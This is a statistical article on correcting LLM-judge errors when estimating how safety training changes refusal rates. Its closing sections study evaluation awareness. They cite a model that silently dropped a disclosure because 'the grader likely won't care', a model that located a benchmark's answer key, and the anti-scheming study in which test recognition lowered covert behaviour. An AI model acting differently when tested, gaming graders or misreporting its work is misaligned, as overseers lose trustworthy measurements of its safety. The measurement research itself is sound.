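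PPI and PPI++ also work with ratings, such as harmfulness scored from 0 to 100, for which sensitivity and specificity are not directly defined.

### Random labels or stable error rates

The Rogan-Gladen estimator requires the scorer's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) to be the same in the validation sample and in the test, though the refusal rate may differ between the two. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) and PPI++ don't require stable error rates, but the labelled replies must be a random sample of the replies under study. In practice, this means labelling a separate sample of replies from each version of the model.

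Suppose the developer labels only the original model's replies and reuses those labels for the trained model. The original model's refusal rate is 60% by both the human labels and the scorer, and the trained model's is 75% by the scorer. Ordinary PPI adds the 15-point difference to 60% and gives 75%. PPI++ first multiplies the difference by the λ of 0.68 from the original model, so it gives about 70%. The Rogan-Gladen estimator gives 80%, which is the true rate.

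PPI++ goes wrong because the probability that a label is correct depends on how common refusals are. Of the original model's replies that the scorer labels as non-refusals, 15% are really refusals. For the trained model the figure is 32%, although Se and Sp are the same. Lee and colleagues demonstrated this problem in a simulation that held the true rate in the test at 50% and varied the true rate in the validation sample from 25% to 75%. The Rogan-Gladen estimator stayed unbiased throughout, but PPI did not.

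If the rates differ only slightly, a biased method can still be more accurate overall because it is less noisy. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (2021) calculates how much the rates must differ before a correction based on Se and Sp is more accurate than one based on how often each label is correct. This threshold depends on the classifier's accuracy, the true frequency and the size of the validation sample.

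### Which method is most precise

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compares estimators of a single rate when the labelled replies are a random sample of the replies under study. It proves that, in large samples, PPI++ has a smaller variance than PPI, which has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator. For yes-or-no labels under these conditions, no standard method has a smaller large-sample variance than PPI++, although maximum likelihood, which fits φ, Se and Sp together, has the same variance.

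The paper's simulations used 2,000 replies, of which people labelled 1%, 5% or 10%. PPI++ typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than PPI did. When Se and Sp were both 0.6 (J = 0.2), the Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals.

The methods ranked similarly in a test on real data. People had voted on which of two chatbots gave the better answer, for three pairs with 414 to 494 votes each. Two language models judged the same answers, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, and the methods could use only 10% of the human votes. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

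But 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval about 25 points wide, so these judges added nothing useful. Lee and colleagues compared the Rogan-Gladen estimator with human labels alone, assuming unlimited scored replies. If Se and Sp are equal, the estimator can be more precise than human labels only when J is at least 0.71 and the rate isn't too close to 0% or 100%. They tried seven judges on votes from the same website, Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that is easier for judges.

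The ranking changes when the target is the difference between two versions. Suppose the developer has 200 random labels and 2,000 other scored replies for each version, all to different prompts. The variance formulas then give these standard errors, in percentage points:

| Method | Original model | Trained model | Training effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| PPI | 2.7 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
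| PPI++ | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Se and Sp estimated separately | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one Se and Sp from all 400 labels | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

PPI++ is best for estimating each rate, but the Rogan-Gladen estimator with shared error rates is clearly best for estimating the effect. Most of its error is common to both rates and cancels when one is subtracted from the other, whereas the two PPI++ estimates have independent labelling errors. The Rogan-Gladen estimate of the effect would still have a standard error of 2.3 points if the developer had labelled only the original model's replies. In large samples, a maximum likelihood fit to both versions with one Se and one Sp would be at least as precise. The extra precision comes from assuming that the scorer is equally accurate on both versions, and the estimate is biased if that assumption is false.

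These calculations also assume that replies are independent, which they may not be if the developer collects several replies per prompt or gives both versions the same prompts. The simplest solution is then the bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times and recalculates the effect each time. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* redraws the test prompts and the labelled items separately, and keeps the two models' replies to each prompt together.

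### When only a range is known

Sometimes the developer has too few labels to estimate Se and Sp well but can rule out extreme values. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes constrained maximum likelihood for such cases. The method finds the values of φ, Se and Sp that make the observed counts most probable, while keeping Se and Sp inside set limits. It uses the counts from both the labelled replies and those with only the scorer's label.

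The limits can come from outside knowledge, such as earlier checks of the same scorer. Shen and colleagues instead calculate them from the human labels, as 75% intervals for each error rate. If the scorer catches 18 of 20 labelled refusals, for instance, the limits on Se are about 78% and 94%. Limits this tight will exclude the true value fairly often. Shen and colleagues accept some bias because the limits also keep the estimate from drifting to implausible values, which reduces its variance.

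At best, the method lowered the mean squared error by only about 9% compared with the other methods that treat all replies alike, roughly as much as 10% more labels would. A second version groups the replies by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates separately for each group. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The largest gains came when there were few human labels.

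If the developer has no human labels and knows only limits on Se and Sp, many combinations of the two explain the scored rate equally well, so the developer gets a range instead of a single estimate. Suppose Se is between 0.85 and 0.95 and Sp is between 0.80 and 0.90. Ignoring chance, the scored rates of 60% and 75% are then consistent with true rates of 53% to 67% before training and 73% to 87% after it. If both versions share the same Se and Sp, the effect is 15 points divided by a J between 0.65 and 0.85, which is 18 to 23 points. Subtracting the ends of the two ranges would give a wider range, 6 to 34 points, because it combines different values of Se and Sp before and after training.

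### Choosing a correction

Without trusted labels, the developer can only report the raw effect and a range like this one, and must defend the limits. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, found in examples from finance and politics that changing the labelling model or its prompt could change the size, sign and significance of an estimate. They conclude that researchers who use model-generated labels for estimation must collect a validation sample.

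Once there are human labels, J indicates how much the scorer can add to them. If the true rate is 50%, Se and Sp are equal, and the supply of scored replies is unlimited, PPI++ makes each human label as informative as 1/(1 − J²) labels used alone. That is 1.1 labels when J is 0.3, 2.3 when it is 0.75, and 5.3 when it is 0.9. If J is around 0.3 or lower, the developer should find a better scorer or rely on the human labels, and should avoid the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

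With only a few dozen labels, confidence intervals are wide whatever the method. Fifty labels used without the scorer give a standard error of about 7 percentage points when the rate is 60%, and adding a good scorer might reduce that to 5. Constrained maximum likelihood is worth trying with this few labels, especially if its limits come from earlier checks of the scorer on similar replies. With a hundred or more random labels from each version, PPI++ is the best default because it doesn't require the scorer to be equally accurate on both versions.

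The Rogan-Gladen estimator with shared error rates suits a developer who has a J of about 0.7 or more, many scored replies and good reason to believe that training did not change the scorer's accuracy. It is the only one of these methods that can give a single estimate when all the labels come from the original model. But without labelled replies from the trained model, the developer cannot check whether the scorer's accuracy changed.

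## Corrections when the scorer errs differently on the trained model

The Rogan-Gladen estimator fails badly in the example where training taught the model to refuse softly. The true refusal rate rose from 60% to 80%, but the scorer's sensitivity fell from 0.90 to 0.70, so the scored rate went from 60% to 59%. A developer who had validated the scorer only on the original model would correct both rates with Se 0.90 and Sp 0.85, getting 60% and 58.7%, an effect of −1.3 points. With the trained model's own sensitivity, J is 0.55 and the corrected rate after training is (0.59 − 0.15)/0.55, or 80%, which gives the true effect of +20 points.

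When both versions share one set of error rates, the corrected effect is simply the scored difference divided by J, here −1/0.75. Dividing by a positive number can't change a sign, so a shared correction never repairs a comparison that points the wrong way. It makes the wrong answer bigger. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* derives the error that sharing puts into the second model's corrected rate:

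error = [φ · change in Se − (1 − φ) · change in Sp]/J

Here φ is the trained model's true rate, and J comes from the original model. In the soft-refusal case, the error is 0.8 × (−0.20)/0.75, or −21.3 points. The same fall in sensitivity lowers the scored rate by only 16 points.

Diet trials that rely on food diaries have the same weakness. Suppose one group is advised to eat less salt, but neither group changes what it eats. The advised participants now know which foods are salty and may leave some out of their diaries, which would lower their recorded intake. Urine tests on a random sample of both groups would reveal this, but tests on only the unadvised group would not, because that group has no reason to leave foods out.

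### A test on questions with known answers

James Fiedler, of the job site Indeed, compared shared and separate corrections in the same paper. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, including 1,290 in mathematics and 717 in biology. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler could calculate the true difference in accuracy between the models from the answer key.

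A random third of the questions served as the validation sample. The shared Rogan-Gladen correction estimated the scorer's error rates from Qwen's labelled answers alone, as if Qwen were an established model with labels and Gemma 3 a new model without any. The separate correction used labels for both models, so it needed twice as many. PPI++ also used labels for both models, but on half of the validation questions, so it needed the same number as the shared correction. The differences below are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

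| | Maths, Mistral Large | Maths, Gemma 4 | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma 3's answers | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| J on Qwen's answers | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| True difference | +0.3 | +0.3 | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw difference | −4.6 | −3.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared | −8.9 | −5.7 | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate | −3.7 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −6.6 |
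| PPI++ | −0.9 | −0.8 | +14.9 | +13.7 |

In biology, Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's, and it accepted most of the wrong answers from both. Gemma 3 was more accurate but looked clearly worse. The shared correction divided the raw difference of −12.7 by Qwen's J of 0.38 and gave −33.0, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. The true difference was positive, so the entire interval had the wrong sign.

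Some of these mistakes may not be real errors, because the judges had to assess the reasoning while the key records only the answer. When a model reaches the right answer with thin reasoning, a judge that marks it down will appear to be wrong. This doesn't weaken the result, because differences in style between two models are also what produce differential error in refusal tests.

Using separate error rates for each model removed the bias caused by sharing them, but the estimated difference was still too imprecise to be useful. With a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers, its interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ estimated the correct direction, but its estimate of the size was off by a factor of three. Its interval with Mistral Large, 5.9 to 23.7, missed the true value of 4.8, and its interval with Gemma 4 only just included it.

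The reason for the overshoot is less clear. When the judge's labels carry almost no information, PPI++ gives them almost no weight and relies on the human labels (here, the answer key). Its estimate for Gemma 3 implies that the model got about 81% of the labelled questions right, against 77% of the test questions. An unlucky split would explain this, but it would have to be quite unlucky. Every biology estimate used the same split, so doubling the labels narrowed the interval to 9.0 to 19.5 but left the estimate at +14.2. A correction can use only the judge's labels and the trusted ones, so no formula could make up for the judge's labels being nearly worthless for Gemma 3 in biology.

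Fiedler also ran the comparison on law and engineering questions. Across the four subjects and two judges, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw difference in all eight cases, and PPI++ was closer than the shared correction in seven. The raw difference was sometimes right by accident. In law, for example, Mistral Large overrated both models by similar amounts, so the raw difference was +2.5 points and the true one +2.6.

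Shared corrections probably did worse in this record than they would in a typical training comparison. The true differences were all under 5 points, so there was little shrinkage to undo, and dividing by J mostly enlarged the errors. The two models also came from different companies, whereas a model keeps most of its ways of responding after safety training. But safety training does change how a model refuses, often on purpose, and the scorer depends on how the model refuses.

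The paper's simulations set a true difference of 5 points and made the judge's sensitivity equal to its specificity. A difference in J of only 0.05 between the two models was enough to make intervals from the shared correction miss the true difference too often, even at moderate values of J. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was more biased than the raw difference, and its intervals were less reliable. PPI++ intervals stayed close to their nominal 95% coverage throughout, though the conditions suited the method.

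Fiedler shows that if all the labels come from one model, PPI++ is unbiased only when its weight λ is 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

### Random labels from both versions

The safest remedy is PPI or PPI++ with a random sample of correctly labelled replies from each version. In the soft-refusal case, suppose people label 200 of the trained model's replies and find 160 refusals, while the scorer finds 118 in the same replies, so its rate is 21 points too low. On the original model, people and the scorer both find 120 refusals, so the average error is zero. PPI in effect subtracts each version's error from its scored rate, which gives refusal rates of 80% for the trained model and 60% for the original.

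This calculation works whatever the cause of the scorer's errors. Training may have changed the scorer's sensitivity, its specificity or both, and the scorer may do worse on long replies or on certain topics. If people read a random sample of replies, that sample will on average contain each kind of mistake in its true proportion. Dell and Rambachan (2026) give this as the attraction of random validation samples in *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*. They say modern AI models are too complicated for researchers to make strong assumptions about their errors, and a random sample makes those assumptions unnecessary. The idea is decades old in econometrics.

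With the same numbers of replies as in the earlier comparison of methods (200 labelled and 2,000 others from each version), PPI++ estimates the effect in the soft-refusal case with a standard error of 3.5 points. The standard error would be 4.5 points with human labels alone and 6.9 with the Rogan-Gladen estimator using separate error rates. The PPI++ interval would be wide, from about 13 to 27 points, but centred on the true effect.

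Design-based supervised learning, a method from Naoki Egami and co-authors, extends the idea to samples in which some replies are more likely to be read than others. The developer sets the probability that people will read each reply. It can differ between replies, but it must be known and never zero. Unread replies keep the scorer's label (1 for a refusal, 0 for a non-refusal), and each reply that people read receives an adjusted one:

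adjusted label = scorer's label + (true label − scorer's label)/probability of reading

Suppose the trained model with soft refusals gives 1,000 replies, and the scorer labels 590 as refusals and 410 as non-refusals. The developer suspects most mistakes are among the 410, so people read half of those and a fifth of the 590.

1. Among the 118 labelled refusals that people read, 6 are really answers. Each of these gets an adjusted label of 1 − 1/0.2, or −4. The 590 adjusted labels add up to 560.
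2. Among the 205 labelled non-refusals that people read, 120 are really refusals. Each gets an adjusted label of 0 + 1/0.5, or 2. The 410 adjusted labels add up to 240.
3. The total is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%.

A label of −4 makes the average right, because each mistake that people find also stands for four similar ones that nobody read, but it has no meaning for a single reply. The developer can replace the scorer's label in the formula with a prediction that may be more accurate, such as one that also uses the reply's length. The average stays unbiased even if that prediction is poor. The prediction must not be fitted to the same labels that correct it, so developers usually fit it on one part of the labelled data and apply it to another. They can also use the adjusted labels in a regression to estimate how the training effect varies with the type of request.

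The correction protects only against the scorer's mistakes. If the trained model's polite wording also misleads the human labellers, the corrected result will include their error. If the labellers skip the longest replies, the stated probabilities of a reply being labelled are wrong, and so is the average.

### Testing whether the errors differ

A developer with labels from both versions of the model can compare the scorer's error rates directly. Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in J with a confidence interval. In Fiedler's view, the interval must contain zero before the developer can use the same error rates for both versions, but this alone is not sufficient.

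J is a poor choice for this comparison because changes in sensitivity and specificity can offset each other. In the engineering questions, Mistral Large's specificity was 16 points lower on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's (interval 7 to 25), while its sensitivity was about 6 points higher. The interval for the difference in J contained zero, yet the shared correction turned a true difference of +1.2 points into an estimate of +20.8. In mathematics, its sensitivity was detectably lower on Gemma 3's answers, by 6 points, but the difference in J was again not statistically significant. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have shown a difference in both subjects.

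Testing sensitivity and specificity separately can also miss the problem. When Gemma 4 judged mathematics answers, its sensitivity was 4 points lower on Gemma 3's answers and its specificity was 1 point higher, but neither difference was significant. The shared correction still estimated a difference of −5.7 points (interval −10.6 to −1.0), when the true difference was +0.3. According to the error formula, the two non-significant differences account for about 5 of the 6 points of error.

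The invented case shows why such tests often detect no change. With 200 random labels from each version, the developer has about 120 real refusals before training and 160 after. If sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.85, a test at the usual 5% level will detect the change only about one time in four. Yet the fall would lower an effect corrected with the old error rates by 5.3 percentage points. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 680 labelled refusals from each version.

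Suppose the scorer's sensitivity, estimated from the labels, is 0.90 on both versions of the model. The interval for the change in sensitivity still extends about 7 points either way, which by the error formula becomes nearly 8 points either way in the corrected effect. The interval for the effect should include this uncertainty, but the shared correction leaves it out.

A developer who has random labels from both versions can skip the test and use PPI++. Fiedler suggests that once a judge has proved stable across a set of models, later comparisons among those models can share labels. This helps only a little in estimating training effects, because every training run produces a new model on which nobody has checked the scorer.

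### When only the original model has labels

Sometimes there are no labels for the trained model, for example when an outside reader has only the published rates. Dell and Rambachan describe two assumptions that would let labels from one sample correct another. Measurement stability assumes that Se and Sp are the same in both samples. Outcome stability assumes that the probability that a given scorer verdict is correct is the same in both. They prove that both assumptions can hold only if the true rates in the two samples are equal or the scorer is perfect. A training effect is a difference in true rates, so if there is one and the scorer is imperfect, at most one of the assumptions can hold.

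Choosing the wrong assumption distorts the estimated effect. If Se and Sp carry over to the trained model, assuming outcome stability shrinks the estimate, much as PPI++ did when all its labels came from the original model. The true effect is multiplied by the squared correlation between the scorer's labels and the true ones, which is 0.56 here, so 20 points become 11. If outcome stability holds instead, assuming stable Se and Sp divides the effect by 0.56, so 20 points become 36.

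Dell and Rambachan advise first considering the direction of causation. A fire changes how a field looks from a satellite, so we can reasonably expect burnt fields to look alike in two regions, even if fires are more common in one of them. Similarly, a reply exists before the scorer reads it, which favours measurement stability for refusal tests. The main threat to satellite measurements is a change in the sensor or the image processing, while the threat to refusal tests is that training changes what refusals look like.

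Measurement stability can be partly checked without new labels. If it holds, the distribution of the trained model's scores must be a mixture of the distributions for the original model's refusals and non-refusals. Suppose a judge sorts replies into "refusal", "unsure" and "answer", and labels 15% of the original model's refusals and 15% of its non-refusals "unsure". About 15% of the trained model's replies should then be labelled "unsure", however often it refuses. If the figure is 35%, the assumption is false. A figure of 15% doesn't prove it true, because if the trained model has learned to refuse by changing the subject, the judge may label more of its refusals "answer" without changing the share labelled "unsure".

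### Bounds and tipping points

Without good reason to believe the error rates stayed the same, the developer can state how much they might have changed and report the resulting range of effects. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* gives the limit used earlier, which is that changes in Se and Sp distort a scored difference by no more than the larger of the two changes. For scored rates of 60% and 75%, with known error rates on the original model and a change of at most d points in each, the true effect lies between (15 − d)/0.75 and (15 + d)/0.75 points. The range is 13 to 27 points if d is 5, and 7 to 33 points if d is 10.

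In the soft-refusal case, suppose the developer allows the trained model's Se to be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.95 and its Sp from 0.80 to 0.90. A scored rate of 59% then fits a true rate between 52% and 82%, and the effect is between −8 and +22 points. This range includes zero, so it doesn't settle whether training helped, but it does include the true effect, which the estimate of −1.3 points missed.

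A tipping point reverses the calculation. The developer asks how far the scorer's accuracy would have to change for the whole result to be an artefact, and then judges whether a change of that size is believable. If the true rate stayed at 60%, a scored rate of 75% requires

0.6 · Se + 0.4 · (1 − Sp) = 0.75

A change in Se alone cannot satisfy this, since Se would have to be 1.15. A change in Sp alone would have to take it from 0.85 to 0.475. Combinations are also possible:

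| Se on the trained model | Sp that would explain the whole gain |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.475 |
| 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 1.00 | 0.625 |

If the trained model's true refusal rate were still 60%, even a scorer that now caught every refusal would have to miscount 37.5% of non-refusals, up from 15%, to label 75 of every 100 replies as refusals. At least 15 of those 75 labels, or 20%, would be false. A developer who can see the replies can rule this out with little work. Suppose people read 50 of the trained model's labelled refusals, chosen at random, and find 2 false ones. If 20% were false, the chance of finding so few would be about 0.1%. Fifty labels are far too few to estimate the size of the effect well, but here they are enough to show that training increased refusals, provided the original model's rate of 60% is reliable.

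### Sensitivity analysis from the ratio alone

A reader who knows nothing about the scorer's error rates can still do a rougher check. VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, work with the ratio of the two scored rates. They wrote for epidemiologists, who often have no validation data. Their method uses two other ratios, each comparing the trained model with the original: the ratio of the sensitivities, and the ratio of the false-positive rates (1 − Sp). Call the larger of these M. If training did not lower the true rate, then

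true ratio ≥ scored ratio/M

If the scored refusal rate grew by more than a factor of M, and neither real refusals nor ordinary answers became more than M times as likely to be labelled as refusals, then real refusals must have increased.

In the main invented case, the scored ratio is 75/60, or 1.25. For the true ratio to be 1, at least one of the two error ratios must reach 1.25. The sensitivity ratio can't, because 1.25 × 0.90 is more than 1. The false-positive rate would therefore have to rise from 15% to at least 18.75%, a specificity of 0.8125 or lower. If neither error ratio exceeds 1.1, the true refusal rate rose by at least 13.6% of its original value.

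The condition on specificity is necessary but far from sufficient for false positives to explain the whole gain. With sensitivity unchanged, specificity would have to fall to exactly 0.475. The rule is much more cautious because it doesn't account for how many labels are false to begin with. Only 6 of the original model's 60 refusal labels per 100 replies are false positives, so increasing false positives by a quarter adds 1.5 points to the scored rate, a tenth of the gain.

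Applying the same theorem to non-refusals narrows the gap. Their scored rate fell from 40% to 25%, a ratio of 0.625. If the true rate did not change, either specificity must have fallen to 0.53 or lower, or the share of refusals that the scorer misses must have fallen from 10% to 6.25% or lower. To explain the results without a training effect, the scorer's error rates must meet both this condition and the first, so a modest drop in specificity is no longer enough by itself. The exact tipping points are still the better choice when the original model's error rates are known.

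### Flipping labels to overturn a result

Kireyev ran a tipping-point analysis on real refusals in the study of whether users leave after being refused. The refusal label marks the supposed cause, and the outcome is whether the user sends another message. Random mislabelling would only shrink the estimated effect. Mislabelling is more dangerous when it is related to what users did next, as with soft refusals that also gave some help.

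For the March 2023 version of GPT-4, a refusal was estimated to lower the share of users who continued by 17.4 percentage points. The published figures imply that about 16.5% of refused users continued and that about 34% would have continued without the refusal. Even if none of the users whose answers were mislabelled as refusals continued, about 51% of the refusal labels would have to be wrong to eliminate the effect. Of every 100 users labelled as refused, the 16.5 who continued would then all be among the 49 who were really refused, a rate of 34%. Another scorer, WildGuard, gave a different label to only 11.7% of these refusals.

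Kireyev repeated this for each of the seven statistically significant results. The share of false refusal labels needed to overturn them ranged from 24% to 51%, which is 2.1 to 7.6 times WildGuard's rate of disagreement. The margin was smaller for refusals mislabelled as answers. For three of the seven results, the share needed was only 1.2 to 1.5 times the rate of disagreement, again under the worst assumption about those users.

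The formula behind these thresholds holds the comparison group's continuation rate fixed, but relabelling conversations changes that rate too. Kireyev flipped labels in two of the data sets and reran the analysis. For GPT-4o, the estimate changed sign at 24.5% false labels, compared with 28.9% from the formula. For the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, it changed sign at 17.6%, compared with 31.5%. A developer whose estimate involves weighting or matching should also rerun the analysis with flipped labels rather than rely on the formula alone.

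Both recalculated thresholds were still at least twice the disagreement rate between the scorers. But scorers can make the same mistakes, so the 17.6% threshold is reassuring only if the true share of false labels is also well below it. Estimating that share requires people to check a random sample of refusal labels.

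## When the model recognises the test

Every correction so far compares the scorer's labels with labels from people who read the same replies. That comparison can't show whether the model behaves differently outside the test. If a model refuses a request because it takes the request for a test, people who read the reply will correctly label it a refusal, even if the model would have complied outside the test.

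Suppose the developer's scorer is perfect, and the model refuses every prompt that it recognises as a test. Let a be the share of test prompts that it recognises. If recognition is unrelated to the type of request, and nothing in ordinary use looks like a test to the model, then

φ = (1 − a)θ + a

| | Disposition (θ) | Recognised (a) | Test behaviour rate (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 20% | 60% |
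| Trained model, if only recognition rose | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Trained model, if recognition stayed the same | 75% | 20% | 80% |

The original model refuses 60 of every 100 test prompts: the 20 it recognises as tests and half of the other 80. If training only makes the model better at spotting tests, so that it recognises 60, it refuses those 60 and half of the other 40, or 80 in total, but users would notice no change. If a had stayed at 20%, the same test results would mean that θ had risen by 25 points.

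Recognition changes φ in the same way that a scorer with perfect sensitivity and a specificity of 1 − a changes the scored rate. The change in φ again splits into two terms:

change in φ = (1 − a before) × change in θ + (1 − θ after) × change in a

When a is fixed at 20%, the first term reduces a true effect of 25 points to 20. When only a changes, the second term is 0.5 × 40, which is a false effect of 20 points. A validation sample would reveal a scorer's low specificity, but it would not reveal this error, because every label is correct.

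Training can plausibly change a. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 open models classify transcripts as tests or real conversations. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Within a model family, versions trained to follow instructions scored 0.05 to 0.17 higher than versions without that training, a larger difference than a tenfold increase in size usually made.

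### Measuring recognition

The easiest way to estimate a is to search the model's reasoning, the text it writes before answering, for remarks about being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Sonnet 5 reports such remarks in about 6% of transcripts from an automated audit, generally in the most extreme scenarios. Software usually does the searching, and it makes mistakes. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) reports that its software agreed with the human label on 90% of 40 transcripts checked by hand.

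A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic has trained a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites results from this tool, which showed signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, 16% of a test of destructive coding and under 1% of real conversations. The descriptions come from another trained model and may be wrong, but the contrast between the tests and real conversations is hard to dismiss.

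Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives an example of a model recognising a test without saying so. The model was auditing expenses, and nothing in its prompt mentioned grading. It found that two rules would count the same receipt twice, and wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, the tool decoded the thought that "the grader likely won't care". The final report gave the double-counted total without the note.

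A third approach is to ask the model to tell real transcripts from synthetic ones. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Opus 5 would undermine safety research, the model mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8% of runs. When AISI instead showed it pairs of transcripts, one real and one a synthetic reproduction, it picked the real one 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7. The 95% figure measures how well the model can tell them apart when asked, but it may not make that comparison during a task. The 9.8% figure leaves out any cases where the model recognised the test without mentioning it. AISI concludes that it can't be confident its results represent behaviour in deployment.

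The measures often disagree. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic reported more stated recognition in that model than in other recent ones, while results from the auditing tool Petri suggested the opposite. Nayan and colleagues compared several measures across their open models and found only 1 of 15 correlations statistically significant. With at most 37 models, they could easily have missed modest correlations, but the measures are clearly not interchangeable.

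Models that appear to recognise a test are sometimes only responding to its format. One Gemma model's AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508 on a set of prompts that included real requests formatted like benchmark questions and test requests phrased casually. It had been classifying almost anything that looked like a benchmark question as a test. This distinction matters less for the training effect than it seems to, because a model that refuses more whenever a prompt is formatted like a benchmark question will have a misleading φ whether or not it recognises that it is being tested.

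### Recognition doesn't always increase refusals

The invented model refuses everything it recognises as a test, but real models are less consistent. Zhuang and Aranguri gave Qwen3-32B, an open model, 55 harmful requests 500 times each. They chose the requests that had prompted the most remarks about testing, and sorted the answers by what the model wrote.

| What the reasoning mentioned | Share of answers | Refusal rate |
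|---|---|---|
| No test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of its abilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| A test of its safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test of something unspecified | 4.0% | 77.2% |

The remaining answers were too short to classify. Refusals were far more common when the model treated the request as a safety test, but only slightly more common when it treated the request as a test of instruction-following. Two models with the same a could therefore have very different gaps between φ and θ.

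Part of the difference comes from the requests, since a blatant request may prompt both a refusal and a remark about testing. Weighting each request equally narrows the gap between "a test of its safety" and "no test" from 45 points to 35. To see whether the remarks themselves affect the outcome, Zhuang and Aranguri inserted sentences about testing into the model's reasoning and let it continue. The insertions changed how often it complied, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the change, so the table is more reliable evidence.

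Recognition can also accompany fewer refusals. Nayan and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 2,587 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task once as real and once as hypothetical. Under the hypothetical framing, outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7%, while signs of test recognition in the model's reasoning rose from 1.7% to 3.9%. Full compliance hardly changed, because most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers. The hypothetical framing could itself reduce refusals, so recognition may not explain the fall. If it does, a test using such prompts would understate how often the model refuses in real use.

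A model that recognises a test of ability can get an inflated score. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, identified the web-research benchmark it was being tested on, BrowseComp, and found the answer key. Recognition could also lower a score if the model deliberately underperformed.

### The anti-scheming study

The best-known case in which training may have changed models' recognition of tests is a study published in September 2025 by the developer OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They trained models against scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that a model's users or developer would not accept. As Vishwarupe and colleagues summarise the results, training reduced the covert behaviour that the researchers observed but increased the models' situational awareness, which includes awareness of being in a test. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers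 suppressed the models' reasoning about their situation and decreased when they introduced reasoning that treated it as a test.

These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation between remarks and behaviour, because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves. Vishwarupe and colleagues take them as direct evidence that recognising the test affects measured safety, and say that part of the improvement may have come from this recognition rather than from a real change in the models' alignment.

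How large a part is a separate matter, and the directions of the results can't settle it. Two invented cases fit them equally well:

| | Covert rate, test not recognised | Covert rate, test recognised | Share recognised | Overall covert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training works: original | 12% | 4% | 25% | 10% |
| Training works: trained | 3% | 1% | 50% | 2% |
| Training only raises recognition: original | 12% | 0% | 17% | 10% |
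| Training only raises recognition: trained | 12% | 0% | 83% | 2% |

In both cases, the covert rate falls by 8 points, recognition rises, and recognition makes covert behaviour rarer. Yet training cuts covert behaviour in unrecognised tests by three-quarters in one case and not at all in the other. Completely suppressing recognition in the trained model would distinguish the two cases, because its covert rate would rise from 2% to 3% if training works and to 12% if it doesn't. A study that suppresses recognition therefore needs to report how much this changes the covert rate in both versions of the model, and to show that it removed most of the recognition.

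Later results suggest that recognising a test often has little effect on a model's behaviour. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 card reports "only modest behavioral effects" from recognition, and Anthropic used the same words about hints of recognition in Opus 4.8. Both judgements are about the behaviour of a finished model. When the estimated effect of training is small, recognition could still account for most of it, even if it changes the model's overall rate only modestly.

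### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the Evaluation Differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like contexts minus its rate in contexts that resemble actual use, for the same tasks. For refusals it is φ − θ, provided that the test uses the same mix of requests as real use. In the invented case where only recognition rose, it is 10 points before training and 30 after. It follows from the definition that

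change in φ = change in θ + change in the Evaluation Differential

so a developer can subtract φ before from φ after and get the right answer only if the Evaluation Differential stays the same.

The definition covers any change in behaviour between the two kinds of context, whatever the cause, and doesn't require evidence that the model is aware of anything. The change can therefore be measured from behaviour alone, but a nonzero value doesn't show whether the model responded to being tested, to the length of the prompt or to its formatting.

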